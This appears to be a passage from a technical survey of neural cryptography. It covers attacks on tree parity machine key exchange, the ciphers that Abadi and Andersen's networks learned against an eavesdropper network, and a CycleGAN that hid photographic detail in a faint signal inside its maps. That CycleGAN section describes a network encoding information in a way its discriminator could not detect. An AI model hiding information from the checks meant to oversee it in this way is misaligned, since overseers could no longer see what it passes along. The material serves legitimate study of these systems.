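4. If the two bits differ, neither party changes anything. If they agree, each party updates only those perceptrons whose sign equals the announced bit, moving every weight up or down by 1 according to its input. A weight that would leave the range stays at the boundary.
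5. The parties return to step 2 until their bits have agreed for 20 to 30 rounds in a row. They then hash the weights into a key.

Klimov, Mityagin and Shamir studied this version in *Analysis of Neural Cryptography*. In the original, the parties update when their bits differ and end up with exactly opposite weights, which does not affect security.

The announced bit doesn't reveal which perceptrons A updated. Suppose A's three signs are +1, −1 and −1. Their product is +1, so A announces +1 and updates only the first perceptron. An eavesdropper who sees the +1 knows that A updated either one perceptron or all three, but four combinations of signs fit, and the bit doesn't make any of them more likely than the others. After t updates there are 4ᵗ possible histories.

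The weights come together because of the boundaries. Suppose L = 3, so no weight can go above 3. One of A's weights is 1, the corresponding weight in B is 3, and both should move up. A's weight becomes 2 and B's stays at 3, so the gap shrinks from 2 to 1. Away from the boundary, a shared move doesn't change the gap. Shared moves therefore never widen a gap, and they eventually close it. In simulations of large networks, Kanter and colleagues found that this took about 410 rounds on average.

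### Why imitation fails

An eavesdropper hears every input and every announced bit, so the obvious attack is to run a third machine and apply the same rule. This would work if each machine had only one perceptron, because the public inputs would determine every update and any machine that followed them would end up with the same weights. With several perceptrons, two machines sometimes update different ones, which tends to push their weights apart.

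Klimov and colleagues showed that the parties suffer fewer of these moves than an imitator does. Take K = 2, and let p be the probability that corresponding perceptrons in two machines give the same sign. A and B announce the same bit if both pairs of perceptrons match, which has probability p², or if both pairs differ, which has probability (1 − p)². They skip all other rounds. When they do update, the probability that a given perceptron makes a coordinated move is therefore

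p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

The eavesdropper cannot make the parties skip a round that is bad for the third machine, so that machine moves in step with A with probability only p. At p = 0.8, the parties coordinate 0.64/0.68 = 94 percent of the time and the third machine 80 percent. The parties have the advantage only when p is above one half, not for every p between 0 and 1 as Klimov and colleagues state. At p = 0.5, both probabilities are one half. The parties start slightly above this point because the rule assigns a fixed sign to a sum of zero, which makes their signs match slightly more often than chance.

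The parties' advantage over the imitator grows as the machines become more alike. *Genetic attack on neural cryptography* (Ruttor, Kinzel and colleagues, 2005) gives a corresponding formula for the frequency of uncoordinated moves when K = 3. If perceptrons differ on 2 percent of inputs, the imitator makes an uncoordinated move 2 percent of the time, but the parties make one only 0.08 percent of the time.

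Klimov and colleagues estimated the net effect for K = 2 from numerical experiments. On average, each update brings A and B closer together. The imitator gets closer to A only until their signs match about 80 percent of the time, after which it tends to move away again. Kanter and colleagues had already found that an observer's machine was likely to drift away completely even when they gave it all but one of the correct weights in each perceptron.

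### The genetic, geometric and probabilistic attacks

Kanter and colleagues had assumed that an imitating network was the most effective attack. Klimov and colleagues tried three others.

The genetic attack starts with one machine and, at each update, replaces every machine with four copies, one for each combination of signs that gives the announced bit. One of the four copies always gets the same update as A. After six updates there are 4,096 machines, more than the limit of 2,500 that Klimov and colleagues set. Whenever the population is over the limit, the attacker instead deletes the machines whose output differs from the announced bit, usually about half of them, and updates the rest normally. In more than half of the tests, at least one machine matched A's weights before B did.

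The geometric attack needs only one machine and corrects it when its output is wrong. Suppose the attacker's three sums are 14, −2 and 9. The signs are +1, −1 and +1, so the output is −1, but A and B both announced +1. At least one of the attacker's signs must be wrong. It is most likely the sign of the perceptron whose sum is −2, since a small error in its weights could change the sign. The attacker flips that sign and then applies the learning rule as if all three signs had been +1. Klimov and colleagues ran the attack from 100 random starting states. The probability that at least one of the 100 machines synchronised with A before B did was above 90 percent. If the machines succeed or fail independently, as Klimov and colleagues suggest, a success rate of a little over 2 percent for each is enough to produce this result.

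In the probabilistic attack, the attacker keeps probabilities for each weight instead of imitating a machine. Each of the seven possible values from −L to L starts with a probability of 1/7. From these probabilities the attacker calculates how likely each perceptron is to output +1, and then revises those estimates using the announced bit. Suppose the probabilities of +1 for the three perceptrons are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, and A announces +1. The attacker adds up the probabilities of the four output combinations that fit and finds that the probability for the third perceptron, the one they knew least about, rises from 0.5 to 0.74, while the other two don't change.

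The attacker then shifts the distribution of each weight in proportion to the chance that its perceptron moved. This step helps even an attacker who knows nothing about the signs. If a weight has an even chance of having moved up by 1, the probability that it is now at 3 rises from 1/7 to 3/14, and the probability that it is at −3 falls to 1/14. Klimov and colleagues report that by the time A and B had converged, the attacker usually assigned a probability close to 1 to the correct values. They give no success rate, and Seoane and Ruttor wrote in *Successful attack on permutation-parity-machine-based neural cryptography* (2011) that nobody had tested this attack on tree parity machines, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the other two. Seoane and Ruttor did use a version of it to break a variant of the protocol with two-valued weights, succeeding more than 80 percent of the time in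 nearly all the standard configurations they tried.

All three attacks are meant to recover the final weights, and Klimov and colleagues point out that this is a different problem from recovering the initial ones. Kanter and colleagues had based part of their case for security on the initial weights. They cited a proof that an observer who sees too few outputs of a parity machine with fixed weights can learn nothing about those weights, and they noted that the boundaries erase the network's initial state. But the key depends only on the final weights. Hitting a boundary a few times erases both a weight's initial value and the effect of an attacker's wrong guess about it, which helps the attacker find the final weights.

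Each of the three attacks runs the protocol's learning rule, which the attacker knows, on guesses about the hidden signs. None of them uses differential or linear cryptanalysis, although Adi Shamir, the third of the cryptographers, had helped invent the differential method. Both methods collect statistics from many inputs encrypted under one fixed key. In this protocol, the secret changes whenever the announced bits agree, so an attacker gets very few bits about any one state, and an eavesdropper cannot choose the inputs. An analyst who knows a network's training method may be able to attack other learned encodings in a similar way, but this protocol is unusually easy to attack because its rule pulls different starting weights together, which ordinary training does not generally do.

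### A wider range of weights, and attackers that vote

Kanter, Kinzel and two colleagues replied in *A secure key-exchange protocol with an absence of injective functions* (2002) that the parties could defend themselves by increasing L. They found that the synchronisation time grows only with L², while the probability of a successful attack falls exponentially with L. The first result is typical of random walks, which take about four times as long to cover twice the distance. The second arises because there is a point beyond which an attacker tends to lose ground, and only a lucky run of moves can carry the attacker past it. When L is larger, each move changes less, so the run has to be longer and is much rarer. *Dynamics of neural cryptography* compares L to the key length of a conventional cipher.

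Adding perceptrons does not work as well. Ruttor (2007), in *Neural Synchronization and Cryptography*, found that with four or more perceptrons, the parties' own synchronisation time grows exponentially with L. With one or two, the geometric attack succeeds too often, which leaves three (K = 3).

The larger range did not stop the next attack. *Cooperating Attackers in Neural Cryptography*, by Shacham, Klein and colleagues, describes 100 geometric attackers that vote. The attackers work separately for roughly the first third of the exchange. After that, on every second round, they all update using whichever of the four possible combinations of signs is most common among them. The vote is better than a typical attacker's guess because individual errors partly cancel. If each attacker's weight vectors have an overlap of 0.64 with A's, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, the average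 of a large group can have an overlap of about 0.8. The attackers vote only on alternate rounds because voting makes them more alike, and 100 identical attackers are no better than one.

This majority attack recovered at least 98 percent of the weights in about half of all exchanges, and increasing L didn't reduce its success. The protocol's designers acknowledged in *Security of neural cryptography* (Mislovaty, Klein and colleagues, 2004) that cooperating attackers could reveal the key.

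Ruttor later traced the constant success rate to the learning rule that Shacham and colleagues had used, which pushes weights towards the boundaries. Under a different rule, in which the public input alone sets the direction of each move, the weights stay evenly spread and the success of the majority attack again falls exponentially, though slowly. Ruttor and colleagues fitted curves to simulations of three attacks under this second rule, with K = 3 and N = 1,000. The curves give these chances of success:

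| Attack | Machines used | L = 10 | L = 20 | L = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geometric | 1 | 1 in 230 | 1 in 180,000 | 1 in 150 million |
| Genetic | up to 4,096 | almost certain | 1 in 9 | 1 in 2,500 |
| Majority | 100 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 120 |

The simulations used 1,000 runs per point, so the smallest of these numbers are extrapolations. The genetic attack is the best of the three up to about L = 22, and the majority attack is best above that.

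Ruttor calculated that the defence needs L = 57 and about 160,000 rounds to reduce the best attack's chance of success to 1 in 10,000. That would be a poor result for a conventional cipher, where an attacker's chance of guessing a 128-bit key is 1 in 2¹²⁸. Matching those odds would take an L of about 520 and more than 13 million rounds, if the fitted curve held that far.

*Neural cryptography with queries* improves the exchange rate. Instead of using random inputs, the parties take turns choosing inputs that produce sums of a set size in their own perceptrons. According to the fits by Ruttor and colleagues, this reduces the majority attack's chance of success at L = 20 from 1 in 21 to about 1 in 28,000. They concluded that the protocol was secure against every attack then known, but they had no proof and warned that a clever new method might still break it completely.

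### The protocol today

Researchers have kept proposing variants, most with little success. Lei, Liao and colleagues (2013) observed in *Two-layer tree-connected feed-forward neural network model for neural cryptography* that after ten years of work, the tree parity machine with three perceptrons still seemed to be the only suitable network. They then constructed some alternatives.

The geometric attack of 2002 still works against at least one recent design. *Synchronization of Tree Parity Machines using non-binary input vectors* (Stypiński and Niemiec, 2021) allowed a wider range of input values to make the parties synchronise faster. *Neural Key Agreement Protocol with Extended Security* (Pleşa, Gheorghe and Ipate, 2025) reports that the geometric attack on this design recovered 65 percent of the key on average and all of it in the worst case.

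Their own remedy is to stop early, once enough weights match to make a key. To find which ones match, one party sends each of its weights with a random decoy, in random order, and the other replies with the positions where it recognises its own weight. In their tests, the geometric attacker then recovered 7 percent of the key on average and at most 27 percent.

But the attacker in these tests did not use the decoy pairs. In the protocol as Pleşa and colleagues describe it, the parties repeat the check after every round with new decoys. When the announced bits differ, the weights don't change, so each real weight appears in two successive pairs, while a decoy rarely appears twice. An eavesdropper who compares the pairs could read off most of one party's weights without training any network, and could then follow that party's machine for the rest of the exchange. Pleşa and colleagues do not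 claim that their protocol is ready for use, and they say that proving security within a standard cryptographic framework remains an open challenge for every neural key agreement protocol.

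## The cipher that Alice and Bob learned against Eve

Tree parity machines produce a key but no cipher. In *Learning to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography*, Abadi and Andersen (2016) gave two networks, Alice and Bob, a shared key and trained them to develop their own cipher while a third network, Eve, tried to read their messages. These are cryptography's stock names for a sender, a receiver and an eavesdropper. Researchers call this method *adversarial neural cryptography*.

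### How the three networks train

Alice receives a 16-bit message and a 16-bit key and outputs a ciphertext of 16 numbers between −1 and 1. Bob receives the ciphertext and the key, Eve receives only the ciphertext, and both try to reconstruct the message. Messages and keys are random, with a fresh key for each message, so a one-time pad is possible. Abadi and Andersen chose a network design that could learn exclusive-or but did not favour it.

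Training works by reducing a number, the loss. Eve's loss is the number of message bits it gets wrong. Alice and Bob share a loss that combines Bob's errors with Eve's:

loss = Bob's error + (8 − Eve's error)² / 8²

The second term is zero when Eve gets 8 of the 16 bits wrong, as she would on average by guessing at random. Abadi and Andersen did not reward Alice and Bob for raising Eve's error further, because an Eve that got all 16 bits wrong could flip them and recover the whole message.

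Squaring makes the penalty for a small leak tiny. The penalty is 1 if Eve reads the whole message, but only 0.016 if Eve gets 7 bits wrong. Abadi and Andersen acknowledge that, for this reason, their trained networks typically let Eve recover slightly more of the message than is possible by guessing. They did not get satisfactory results from loss functions without the square.

Training alternates between the two sides, and Eve gets two batches of examples for every one that Alice and Bob get. In one successful run, Alice and Bob first found a code that Eve gradually learned to read. Around step 10,000 they began to make their messages harder for Eve to read, and by about step 15,000 Bob made almost no errors and Eve did little better than guessing. Abadi and Andersen suggest that the early codes may be as simple as ROT-13, and that later ones make better use of the key.

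### What fresh eavesdroppers recovered

Six of the twenty runs with 16-bit messages failed, either because Bob's error stayed above 0.05 bits or because Eve's never rose above 7.3. For the other fourteen, Abadi and Andersen stopped training Alice and Bob and trained five new Eves from scratch against each pair, for up to 250,000 steps. These Eves got between 4.67 and 6.97 bits wrong, with a mean of 6.1. Abadi and Andersen counted a run as a success if Eve still got at least 6 bits wrong on average, a threshold they call somewhat arbitrary. Ten of the twenty runs met it.

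Against a one-time pad, no Eve could average fewer than 8 wrong bits, however long it trained, so a mean of 6.1 proves that the ciphertexts carry information about the messages. If Eve gets a fraction e of n random bits wrong, the ciphertext must carry at least n × (1 − H(e)) bits of information, where H(e) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability e. That minimum is about 0.7 bits for 6.1 wrong bits out of 16, and about 2.1 bits for 4.67.

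The true leak may be larger. Eve could reach the same score by reading nearly four bits perfectly and guessing the other twelve, which would take almost four bits of information. Abadi and Andersen report only the total error, but an analyst who recorded the error for each message bit could check whether this happened. Eve may also have missed patterns that a better codebreaker would find.

Even a slight advantage for Eve becomes serious if Alice sends the same message repeatedly under different keys. Suppose Eve gets each bit wrong 38 percent of the time, and her errors depend on the key and are independent from one ciphertext to the next. A majority vote of her guesses from 101 ciphertexts would then get each bit wrong less than 1 percent of the time. With a one-time pad, extra ciphertexts under fresh keys would not help her.

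Results for 32-bit and 64-bit messages were broadly similar. Abadi and Andersen also tried public-key encryption, in which Alice and Eve both know a public key and only Bob has the matching secret key. In most of these runs, a fresh Eve could decrypt the messages nearly as well as Bob. In one run, five fresh Eves all failed, but after Alice and Bob trained further, Eve could read their messages. Abadi and Andersen think the networks had probably stumbled on some "security by obscurity", meaning that the cipher was safe only while Eve had not worked out the rule.

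### A small differential analysis

For one successful run, Abadi and Andersen changed a single key bit, kept the message constant and looked at how the ciphertext changed. Typically, three to six of its 16 numbers changed markedly and others changed slightly. Changing a message bit affected the ciphertext in a similar way.

This is a small differential analysis. The input difference is one key bit, and the output difference is the set of ciphertext numbers that change. Flipping one key bit would change exactly one ciphertext bit in a one-time pad and about half of the bits in a good conventional block cipher. The result rules out a plain exclusive-or of message and key and shows that the ciphertext depends on both. It does not show what the network computes, and Abadi and Andersen say their analysis was not exhaustive.

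A full analysis would record which outputs change, in which direction, and whether the same ones change for every message. The last point matters most for secrecy. Suppose a message bit p and a key bit k are each −1 or 1, and a cipher outputs their sum, p + k. Flipping k shifts the output by 2, whatever the message. But half the time the output is −2 or 2, which reveals the message bit. Exclusive-or corresponds to the product p × k, apart from the sign. Flipping k then reverses the effect of p, so the output alone reveals nothing. An analyst can test for this reversal by flipping a message bit under many keys. If the bit's effect on the output has the same sign under most keys, the cipher leaks.

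The network's design provides another clue. Alice's first layer computes 32 weighted sums of the 32 input bits. The remaining four layers slide small windows along those sums and apply the same weights at every position. Working through the window sizes shows that each ciphertext number is the same function of five neighbouring sums, apart from effects at the ends:

cᵢ = g(s₂ᵢ, s₂ᵢ₊₁, s₂ᵢ₊₂, s₂ᵢ₊₃, s₂ᵢ₊₄)

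Each sum therefore affects two or three neighbouring outputs. A key bit with a large weight in two of the sums would markedly change three to six outputs, the same range that Abadi and Andersen observed. The match may be a coincidence. If it isn't, the affected outputs should form one or two clusters, which is easy to check.

An auditor with the weights could go much further. Meraouche (2023), in *Learning cryptography using adversarial neural networks*, considers an exact formula for such a cipher possible in theory but very laborious to produce. That seems too pessimistic for a network of this size. Leaving aside any constant terms, the 32 sums have 1,024 weights and the function g has 44, so the exact formula would fit on a few pages. The hard part is explaining what g does with the key.

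### Randomness tests

Cryptographers often test a new cipher by checking whether its output looks random. *Automatic Encryption Schemes Based on the Neural Networks* (Zhang, James and colleagues, 2017) studied the statistical behaviour of Abadi and Andersen's scheme and extended it to stronger adversaries. Largely the same group continued this work in a longer article, *Security analysis and new models on the intelligent symmetric key encryption* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2019). According to Meraouche, they found that the ciphertexts failed the randomness tests of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and were weak against statistical attacks such as the chi-squared test.

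A chi-squared test compares how often each value occurs with how often it should. For example, 1,000 random bits should contain about 500 ones, and a count at least 50 away from that occurs about once in 600 samples. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is similar but works on real numbers, comparing the share of outputs below each value with the expected share. The NIST tests check a sequence of bits for many patterns, so an analyst first has to convert the network's real-valued outputs to bits.

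The failed tests only distinguish the ciphertexts from random data. They don't recover the cipher's rule, or even prove that the cipher leaks. If Alice used a perfect one-time pad and added a 0 to the end of every ciphertext, the output would fail a randomness test but the message would stay secret. Abadi and Andersen trained Alice to keep Eve from reconstructing the message, but didn't require the ciphertext to look random. Meraouche concludes only that the ciphertexts might contain information about the key or the message.

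A cipher can also pass every randomness test and still be useless. If the messages are random and Alice only rearranges their bits, the ciphertexts are random too. The tests are more informative if the analyst encrypts one fixed message under many random keys, because any pattern in the output must then come from how the cipher uses the key.

### A network that reduces to equations

In *Learning Perfectly Secure Cryptography to Protect Communications with Adversarial Neural Cryptography* (2018), Coutinho, de Oliveira Albuquerque and colleagues objected that Abadi and Andersen had not shown what cipher their networks learned. They wrote that being secure against another neural network "means nothing in terms of real security". They built a much simpler network, CryptoNet, whose rule they could read after training.

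CryptoNet turns each message bit and key bit into an angle, 0 for the bit 0 and π (half a turn) for the bit 1. For each ciphertext bit, it computes a weighted sum of the angles and converts the result back with the formula (1 − cos a)/2. If two bits equal 1 and have weight 1, their angles add up to a full turn, which converts back to 0, as in exclusive-or. An odd weight includes a bit in the exclusive-or and an even weight leaves it out, so rounding the trained weights to whole numbers turns the network into a list of exclusive-or equations.

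Alice and Bob both used the same CryptoNet, so encrypting twice with the same key had to return the original message. Coutinho and colleagues trained it in three settings. One had no Eve. In another, Eve saw only the ciphertext and tried to reconstruct the message, as in the 2016 experiment. In the third, Eve made a simplified chosen-plaintext attack, in which it received two messages and the ciphertext of one, and had to identify which one Alice had encrypted.

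| Eve in training | Bits | Runs | Bob decrypts without errors | One-time pad |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 4 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| None | 8 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| None | 16 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Ciphertext only | 4 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| Ciphertext only | 8 | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Ciphertext only | 16 | 20 | 11 | 0 |
| Two messages | 4 | 20 | 19 | 19 |
| Two messages | 8 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Two messages | 16 | 20 | 20 | 19 |

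Every scheme learned without an adversary was insecure. One ignored the key and only swapped two pairs of message bits. The networks learned a one-time pad in 4 of 60 runs against the ciphertext-only Eve and in 58 of 60 runs against the two-message Eve.

### Sums that cancel the key

Most of the schemes that Alice and Bob learned against the ciphertext-only Eve fail because they use the same key bit more than once. The smallest example has two message bits and one key bit:

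c₁ = p₁ ⊕ k₁

c₂ = p₂ ⊕ k₁

Adding the two ciphertext bits cancels the key and leaves c₁ ⊕ c₂ = p₁ ⊕ p₂. Listing all the cases shows what this reveals:

| Message | Ciphertext if k₁ = 0 | Ciphertext if k₁ = 1 | Sum of the ciphertext bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 00 | 00 | 11 | 0 |
| 01 | 01 | 10 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 01 | 1 |
| 11 | 11 | 00 | 0 |

An eavesdropper who sees 01 knows that the message is 01 or 10. The key hides which message in the pair was sent, but not which pair it belongs to. This is the same failure as using a one-time pad twice, except that here the key repeats within a single message.

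Coutinho and colleagues print an 8-bit cipher that a CryptoNet learned against the ciphertext-only Eve. Each ciphertext bit is the exclusive-or of a message part and a key part:

| Ciphertext bit | Message part | Key part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| c₀ | p₀ | k₃ |
| c₁ | p₃ | k₀ |
| c₂ | p₂ | k₀ ⊕ k₃ ⊕ k₄ ⊕ k₅ ⊕ k₆ ⊕ k₇ |
| c₃ | p₁ | k₀ |
| c₄ | p₄ | k₁ |
| c₅ | p₅ | k₂ |
| c₆ | p₆ | k₂ |
| c₇ | p₇ | k₁ |

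Coutinho and colleagues point out that c₁ ⊕ c₃ = p₁ ⊕ p₃, which does not depend on the key. The same is true of two more sums: c₄ ⊕ c₇ = p₄ ⊕ p₇ and c₅ ⊕ c₆ = p₅ ⊕ p₆. Each ciphertext therefore reveals three bits of information about the message and leaves only 32 of the 256 possible messages. If the attacker already knows that p₁ is 0, perhaps because it is the leading bit of an ASCII character, then c₁ ⊕ c₃ equals p₃.

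Gaussian elimination finds every such sum. The analyst writes each key part as a row of zeros and ones and looks for sets of rows that add to zero. If r of the n rows are independent, there are n − r independent key-free sums, and the ciphertext reveals exactly that many bits about a random message. In this cipher r is 5, because three pairs of outputs have the same key part: c₁ and c₃, c₄ and c₇, and c₅ and c₆.

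If all n rows are independent, no key-free sum exists. Different keys always produce different patterns of flipped bits, and every possible pattern is equally likely. The cipher is therefore as secure as a one-time pad, even if some ciphertext bits depend on several key bits, as c₂ does.

An analyst can find the leaks without seeing the equations. An analyst who can choose the plaintext only needs to have Alice encrypt the all-zero message under twenty fresh keys, which can stay hidden from the analyst. The message terms are then zero, and c₁ equals c₃ in every ciphertext. Elimination on the twenty ciphertexts gives all the key-free sums. If the cipher had no key-free sums, an apparent one would occur by chance in only about one in 4,000 attempts.

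With known plaintext, the analyst collects perhaps forty messages and their ciphertexts, then uses elimination to look for sums of message and ciphertext bits that never change. This is linear analysis without the key bits. A sum that never changes has a bias of one half, the largest possible.

If a cipher is not exactly linear, the analyst has to look for sums that are only biased. With 8-bit messages and ciphertexts, there are 65,536 combinations to test. Over 1,000 pairs, chance alone will produce biases of about 0.07 in some combinations, so only larger biases deserve attention. Abadi and Andersen's 16-bit cipher would have about four billion combinations if the analyst kept only the sign of each output, and a computer could still test them all. But because this search ignores the size of the outputs, it could miss a leak there, like the one in p + k.

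### Whether weak adversaries caused the weak ciphers

Coutinho and colleagues conclude that a very powerful adversary is needed to force networks to learn a strong cipher. The increase from 4 one-time pads to 58 is impressive evidence for this, but "powerful" can mean several things.

More training could not have improved the ciphertext-only Eve's score against the 8-bit cipher. Eve was scored on each bit separately, and when the message is random, the leaked fact that p₁ equals p₃ does not help predict either bit. If Eve guesses the same value for both, it gets both right half the time and both wrong half the time, an average of one error in the two bits. Even a perfect ciphertext-only Eve would score the same as against a one-time pad, so training would not push Alice and Bob to remove the leak.

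The two-message Eve can exploit the same leak. If the two messages differ in any of the three key-free sums, Eve can tell which one Alice encrypted. Two random messages differ in at least one of these sums with probability 7/8, and in the remaining cases Eve guesses. This Eve should therefore be right about 94 percent of the time, or every time if it could choose the two messages, even though the cipher looks perfect to the ciphertext-only Eve.

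Other changes to Eve's task might have had a similar effect. If Eve were scored on guessing the whole message, its score would reflect the rise in its chance of success from 1 in 256 to 1 in 32. If the messages had some structure, as English text does, the original Eve could also use key-free sums to make better guesses about single bits.

Abadi and Andersen's results point to a different weakness, in the Eve used for training. Fresh Eves with the same task and information got 6.1 bits wrong on average, while the original got more than 7.3 wrong. The original probably did worse because Alice and Bob kept changing the cipher while it trained. More training for Eve would probably have helped here, but the squared penalty would still have done little to make Alice and Bob close a small leak.

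Coutinho and colleagues changed more than Eve's task. The ciphertext-only Eve trained on two batches for every batch that Alice and Bob received, while the two-message Eve trained on twenty. They also gave Eve's success more weight in Alice and Bob's loss and built the new Eve from the same exclusive-or operations as CryptoNet, which suited it well to breaking CryptoNet's ciphers. An experiment that varied only the task would separate these effects. The argument about single bits does show that the task was an obstacle, because no amount of training could have overcome it.

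CryptoNet's design also made success easier. Once its weights are close to whole numbers, it can only express exclusive-or formulas, and any such cipher without key-free sums is as good as a one-time pad. A larger network can defeat a particular Eve in many other ways. Coutinho and colleagues recognise this and call designing a strong enough adversary for the general case a hard open problem.

Meraouche describes one larger network that also learned exclusive-or equations, for 42-bit messages. Its designers added two attackers. One tried to tell real ciphertexts from random ones, and the other received the key, which was meant to make Alice and Bob rely partly on keeping their own weights secret. The first attacker is a sensible addition, but relying on secret weights violates Kerckhoffs's principle. Secret weights also provide no protection if the network really did learn a list of exclusive-or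 equations, because an attacker with the key and some known messages could solve for the equations.

The two-message task is a simplified form of a standard test in cryptography. *Empirical Ciphertext Distinguishability Testing of KEMs and Hybrid Encryption via Deep Learning* (2026) gives the formal version for public-key encryption, in which a cipher is secure only if no efficient attacker can do noticeably better than guessing. For ciphers with a shared key, the standard test also lets the attacker request other encryptions under the same key. A one-time pad fails that test because one known message reveals the key. Coutinho and colleagues used a new key for each message, so their networks learned encryption that is secure for only one message per key. Their work leaves open whether a network can learn to protect a long message with a short key, as ordinary ciphers do.

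Better adversaries for this task now exist. In *NeuralCPA*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a network to play the two-message game against versions of human-designed ciphers, including PRESENT, that had fewer rounds than the real ones. They report that it chose the right message between 51 and 76.4 percent of the time. If such a network replaced Eve, Alice and Bob would have to learn a stronger cipher than those it can already break, but they would have no reason to improve further once it could only guess.

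### A later design and its seventy keys

In *Transformers*, Tyler, Fadul and Reising (2024) trained an 8-bit version of Abadi and Andersen's network and tested how much its output depended on the key. They rounded each output number to four bits and encrypted all 256 messages under 70 keys. For a given message, about 96 percent of the ciphertext bits matched the most common value for their position across all the keys. If the key had fully determined whether each bit flipped, the share would have been close to 50 percent. One of the messages they examined more closely gave the same ciphertext under all four keys they tried.

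Bob still recovered 99.5 percent of the message bits. An analyst could therefore try a simple known-plaintext attack by recording one typical ciphertext for each message and matching each new ciphertext to the closest one on record. The result is hard to reconcile with the 2016 bit-flip test, in which flipping a single key bit markedly changed several outputs. The 8-bit network may have learned an unusually poor cipher, or the rounding may have removed much of the key's effect.

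Tyler and colleagues built their own network, RANDOM, whose ciphertext bits took each value under exactly half of the keys. They concluded that it met the requirements of a one-time pad. But their measure is calculated one ciphertext bit at a time, so, like the ciphertext-only Eve, it can miss information revealed by combinations of bits. A cipher that added the same key bit to all eight message bits would also get a perfect score, although it would reveal seven bits of information about every message.

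In Tyler and colleagues' equations, RANDOM processes each position separately and multiplies message values by key values, so each ciphertext bit depends only on the message bit and key bit in the same position. Bob can decrypt only if that ciphertext bit is the message bit, its opposite, the exclusive-or of the message and key bits, or the opposite of that. Some of the trained networks sent the message unencrypted, and the researchers discarded them. The perfect score leaves only exclusive-or and its opposite. Tyler and colleagues hoped that retraining such networks would give a new cipher each time and force attackers to start again, but retraining RANDOM can only change which positions use exclusive-or and which use its opposite.

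The choice of keys makes the exclusive-or insecure. Tyler and colleagues used only keys with four ones and four zeros, of which there are 70. A one-time pad for 256 possible messages needs at least 256 keys, so an eavesdropper who sees one ciphertext can rule out at least 186 messages. The restriction also creates a sum that does not depend on the key. The bits of every key add up to 0 modulo 2, so the sum of the eight ciphertext bits modulo 2 always equals that of the eight message bits, or always differs from it if the network flips an odd number of bits by default.

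## The image translator that hid photographs in maps

Alice and Bob developed a cipher because their training rewarded secrecy. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler, 2017) describes a hidden code that arose without that reward. A network that translated aerial photographs into street maps and back restored details of the photographs that nobody could see in the maps.

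### Why the training loss rewards a hidden signal

*Unpaired Image-to-Image Translation using Cycle-Consistent Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Park and colleagues, 2017) introduced CycleGAN, which learns to translate between two collections of images without matching pairs. In the map version, a network F turns photographs into maps and a network G turns maps into photographs. Two more networks, the discriminators, learn to tell generated images from real ones, and training penalises F and G whenever a discriminator succeeds.

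This penalty makes the maps look realistic, but F could satisfy it with a realistic map of the wrong place. Zhu and colleagues therefore added a *cycle-consistency loss*, which compares each image with the result of translating it there and back:

loss = average of ‖G(F(x)) − x‖ + average of ‖F(G(y)) − y‖

Here x is a photograph, y is a map, and the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute pixel differences between two images. This loss had ten times the weight of the discriminators' penalties.

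The loss can reach zero only if every photograph has its own map. But many photographs fit the same street map, because a map doesn't show the colour of a roof or the position of a tree. If F drew an ordinary map, G would have to guess these details. The guess with the lowest average loss is the median value of each pixel, which would still be wrong about most trees.

F can avoid this penalty by adding a faint signal that carries the missing details. F is penalized for the signal only if the discriminator detects it, which is difficult. Bashkirova, Usman and Saenko (2019) point out in *Adversarial Self-Defense for Cycle-Consistent GANs* that the discriminator is never given a real and a generated image with the same content.

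The map also has plenty of room for a hidden signal. A 256-by-256 colour image, the size that Zhu and colleagues used, consists of 196,608 numbers. If each number stored one bit by shifting a single brightness level, the map would hold about 24 kilobytes, roughly the size of a JPEG photograph with the same dimensions.

F and G train together, so they can develop a shared code, much as Alice and Bob did. But no Eve is trying to read it, so training only pushes them to make the signal hard to see.

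### Locating the signal

Chu and colleagues trained a CycleGAN on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps for 500 epochs, or passes through the data. They then gave it a photograph, from outside the training set, of a white roof with a pattern of black dots. The roof was solid grey in the generated map, yet the photograph the network reconstructed from that map had every dot in the right place. They saw the same effect with nearly every photograph they tried, and with other collections of images.

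The researchers zoomed in on regions of the generated map that looked solid and found a surprising amount of variation. They amplified it with adaptive histogram equalisation, which increases contrast in the neighbourhood of each pixel, and did the same to a real map for comparison. The generated map had a fine-grained texture that the real one lacked. This comparison is an informal distinguisher, but it can't show that the texture carries the photograph, since a network might leave meaningless texture in anything it draws.

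To test whether the texture mattered, Chu and colleagues added random noise z to the map and measured how much the restored photograph changed:

V = average of ‖G(F(x) + z) − G(F(x))‖

Averaged over 50 photographs, V was already close to its maximum when the noise had a standard deviation of three of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file, which is too faint to see. Saving the map as a lossy JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction.

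Chu and colleagues also varied how strongly the noise was correlated between nearby pixels. V fell quickly as the correlation length increased and reached its minimum at 2 (presumably pixels). Correlated noise raises or lowers the values of neighbouring pixels together and leaves the differences between them largely intact, so G evidently relies on those differences. They concluded that most of the information about the photograph is in a high-frequency, low-amplitude signal (faint variations over very short distances).

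A network can be sensitive to noise without reading a hidden message, so the test needs a comparison with a translation that has nothing to hide. Bashkirova and colleagues later provided one, using frames from the video game Grand Theft Auto V and label maps, which colour each pixel by the type of object it belongs to. A game frame can openly show everything in a label map, so translating a map into a frame and back needs no hidden signal. In that direction, the error grew in proportion to the noise they added to the frame. A label map can't show all the detail of a frame, and when they translated a frame into a map and back, the error rose steeply and levelled off at about ten brightness levels of noise.

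### Adding trees to a photograph

Chu and colleagues then ran what amounts to a differential analysis with chosen inputs. They edited a tree onto a grass field in a photograph x, in one place to make x′ and in another to make x″. They translated all three photographs and subtracted the maps:

Δ′ = F(x′) − F(x)

Δ″ = F(x″) − F(x)

Subtracting one map from another removes whatever they have in common, including the visible streets, much as taking a difference removes the key in a cipher. This is useful because isolating the whole signal would require a clean copy of the generated map, which nobody has.

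Chu and colleagues added both differences to the original map and translated the result back. The restored photograph contained both trees and no unexpected artefacts. Scaling either difference changed the photograph roughly in proportion. For changes of this size around this one map, G is therefore approximately linear:

G(F(x) + Δ′ + Δ″) ≈ G(F(x)) + (change due to Δ′) + (change due to Δ″)

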